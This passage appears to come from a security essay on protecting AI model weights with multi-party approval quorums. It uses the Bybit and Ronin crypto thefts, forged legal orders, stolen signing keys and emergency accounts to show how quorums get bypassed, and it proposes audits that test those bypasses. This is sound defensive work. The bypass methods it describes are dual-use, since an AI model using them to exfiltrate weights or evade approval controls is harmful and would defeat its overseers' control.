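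A duress signal is a hidden call for help, such as a second PIN that appears to approve the request but alerts the security team. It works safely only if every transfer has a delay, because attackers who expect a transfer to start at once will notice when it doesn't and may retaliate against their hostages. With a standard one-day wait, the system can show the usual "approved, waiting" message while it blocks the request and the police decide what to do.

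The signal may fail because an insider has told the gang about it, or because a parent whose child is in danger decides not to risk using it. The company should therefore never depend on it. It should tell approvers to obey an armed robber and promise not to punish them for doing so. The egress limit and the other quorum can then protect the weights without anyone having to resist.

### What a state can compel

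A state can coerce people through the law, without kidnapping them. It can order a company to hand over data, fine it for refusing, and in some cases jail the people responsible. If all the approvers live in one country, the same order can reach all of them.

Some of these powers are broad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. With a judicial commissioner's approval, British ministers can issue a notice requiring a communications company to maintain the technical means to hand over data. The company usually can't disclose the notice. The U.S. CLOUD Act of 2018 requires service providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if they store it abroad. Governments wrote these laws mainly for communications and customer records, so it is unclear how far they would apply to a developer's weights.

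If the developer alone controls the encryption key, a cloud provider that receives a legal order can hand over only encrypted files. Encryption helps much less when the order goes to the developer, which can be told to decrypt the files. Putting one or two approvers in another country makes it harder to compel approval quietly, but a government can still threaten the company's local staff, buildings and income. Designing a quorum specifically to defy a court may also be illegal.

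The quorum can reasonably check whether a legal order is genuine and what it covers. In 2021 hackers posing as police used forged emergency requests to obtain customer data from Apple and Meta. A company lawyer should call the court or agency on a number found independently of the order, and ask whether officials could inspect the model on the company's premises instead of taking a copy. The approval log should record the order even if the law requires the entry to be sealed. Otherwise an auditor who later discovers that a copy was taken can't tell whether the transfer was lawful or a theft.

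### Deception at Bybit

On 21 February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in ether, in a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. Bybit's staff had meant to make a routine transfer from a well-protected reserve wallet to one used for daily business. Several people signed the transaction, as the reserve wallet, a multisig, required.

They prepared and reviewed the transaction on a website run by a company called Safe. The attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and altered the site's code to target Bybit's wallet. The signers saw the transfer they expected, but they signed an instruction to replace the program that controlled the wallet. The replacement let the attackers empty the wallet without any further signatures.

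Every signer had a separate key on a separate device, but the attackers did not have to steal any keys because all the signers relied on the same website to show them what they were signing. The devices could have provided an independent check, but they displayed the transaction in a technical form that was hard to interpret. Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, said afterwards that he had not fully checked the transaction on his device.

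The defense is an independent display. For weights, the approver's signing device should receive the request itself, interpret it and show it in plain words, such as "copy these 400 files to this machine by Friday." The device's software should come from a different team than the approval website, and nobody who can change the website should be able to change the device. The approver compares the two screens and signs only what the device shows. If the device can't interpret a request, it should refuse to sign, because approvers who regularly see raw code will get used to approving it.

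Approvers should also have narrower powers than they did at Bybit, where the signatures that could authorize a payment could also replace the wallet's program. The device that unwraps the data key should accept an export approval only for an export. Changing the approval rules should require different keys and a delay, so that approvers deceived by a forged screen during a routine transfer can't sign away control of everything.

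An independent display would not reveal that an accurate request has a dishonest purpose, so someone still has to confirm who owns the destination.

The attackers restored the normal website code within minutes. Investigators recovered the altered version from stored web files, and the blockchain permanently recorded the real transaction. An AI developer has no such public record, so it should save each signed request with an image of what the approver's screen displayed, somewhere the approval system's administrators can't edit. A mismatch between the two would show that the approver had been deceived.

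### Bypass at Ronin

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game *Axie Infinity*. In March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and $25.5 million worth of another cryptocurrency, around $600 million in total, from the bridge that moved funds between Ronin and Ethereum. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, which were computers run by supposedly separate parties.

Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of the nine validators. In November 2021, when it was struggling with heavy traffic, the Axie DAO, an organization associated with the game, allowed it to sign on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Thieves who got into Sky Mavis's systems in March could therefore obtain the five signatures they needed without the other four validators.

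The effective quorum is the smallest number of independent parties that an attacker has to compromise. At Ronin it was one. Suppose each party has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. With nine separate parties, the chance that at least five are compromised is about one in 80 million. When Sky Mavis alone could produce five signatures, it was at least one in a hundred. If someone had withdrawn the DAO's old permission, the thieves would have needed Sky Mavis and at least one of the other five validators, and the chance would have been

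$$0.01 \times (1 - 0.99^5) \approx 0.0005$$

or about one in 2,000. Withdrawing one unused permission would have made the bridge roughly 20 times safer on these assumptions. Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine after the theft, which meant that its own four keys would need four others. (It also meant that two unavailable validators could block a withdrawal.)

An AI developer should count organizations and administrators rather than signatures. If an approver on vacation delegates her vote to a fellow approver, the quorum shrinks by one person, so the system should either prohibit delegation or prevent anyone from voting twice. Any delegation should expire automatically.

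Sky Mavis did not notice the theft for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so no user will report them missing, and the developer has to find the theft in its own records.

An attacker can also get around a quorum by stealing administrator powers. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the email of senior U.S. officials. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it before the attack. State Department staff discovered the intrusion when they noticed unusual entries in their email logs. If an AI company's approval service accepted a login as proof of identity, someone with a similar key to the company's login system could vote as every approver.

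Hardware keys prevent this only if nobody can quietly register a replacement. When anyone resets an approver's account or adds a key to it, the system should suspend that approver's vote for a week and notify the other approvers. This will annoy an approver who really has lost a key, but a pool of seven can manage with six for that long.

### Emergency access

Companies also create bypasses deliberately, because login systems fail, approvers get sick, and servers break at night. Microsoft advises customers to keep at least two emergency accounts with permanent top-level powers in case nobody can log in normally. This is sensible for keeping a company running, but any one of these accounts could probably rewrite the rules that protect the weights.

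Most emergencies involving weights don't require anyone to export the weights. A developer can list the likely emergencies in advance and give staff only the powers each one requires. The table gives examples.

| Emergency | What one person on duty may do | What still needs a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| A theft seems to be in progress | Cut network links and suspend keys | Restoring access |
| The approval service is down | Keep approved servers running | Any export, which has to wait |
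| Inference servers fail to start | Restart them or restore the last approved version | Using new servers or programs |
| Fire or flood threatens the main site | Send encrypted files to a standby site approved in advance | Decrypting the files there |

The arrangement in the last row removes the strongest argument for an emergency export. In a fire, the files can be moved out of the building immediately, but they stay unreadable until the approvers have had time to meet. This works only if the key is stored somewhere else and someone has tested the standby site beforehand.

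A few failures, such as a broken login system, may still require an account with full powers. As with the root login, different people should hold its password and its hardware key, each in a separate safe. Opening either safe should alert staff outside the infrastructure team by a route that doesn't depend on the broken system. The account should stop working after an hour or two, and someone who took no part should review every action the next day. Afterwards the company should change the password and key, because people have now seen them.

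The emergency account also needs practice runs, because an untested one may fail when the developer needs it, as the corroded locks would have if the railway had suddenly gone back to using both keys. If practice is too much trouble, the developer can do without emergency access, as SL5 requires, and accept the risk of losing the data.

### Tests for an auditor

An auditor from outside the company can test the defenses against all of these failures without touching a real model. Administrators should already be trying to export a dummy file alone. The auditor should first repeat that test from their accounts and from those of an engineer and a maintainer of the approval service. The auditor should then try the export with every approval except one, leaving out a different one each time, because an inspector in 1855 who tested only the working locks would have found nothing wrong. The company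 fails if the file gets out, even if an alarm sounds a minute later. The auditor should also record how long it takes anyone to ask about a blocked attempt.

The next tests use false requests, again for dummy files. A developer can plant faults in some requests to test its own approvers. Others should imitate the public cases, for example with an approval page that shows a different destination from the signing device, a forged court order, or an urgent message from the chief executive. A separate drill can test whether a duress signal reaches the security team and whether the screen still looks normal to someone standing behind the approver.

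The auditor then starts from the existing copies and looks for the approval behind each one, because starting from the approvals would miss any copy that nobody approved. The auditor can check every backup and offline drive, but may have to sample the thousands of inference servers. If 3 percent of the copies had no valid approval, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The auditor should also review standing machine permissions and delegated votes. Each should have an owner who can explain why it is still necessary, which nobody could have done for the Axie DAO's old permission.

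The auditor should also count refusals. Approvers who have never refused a request may be approving requests without reading them, or they may not have received any that deserved refusal. If 2 percent of requests deserve refusal, the chance that 100 in a row contain none of these is about 13 percent. For 300 requests, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent, and the auditor should ask why none were refused. Requests that people withdrew or corrected after an approver's question should count as refusals, because they show that someone was reading.

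Each use of the emergency account should match a real incident in the company's records and be reviewed by someone who wasn't involved. If engineers use the account every week, they have probably found it quicker than asking for approval.
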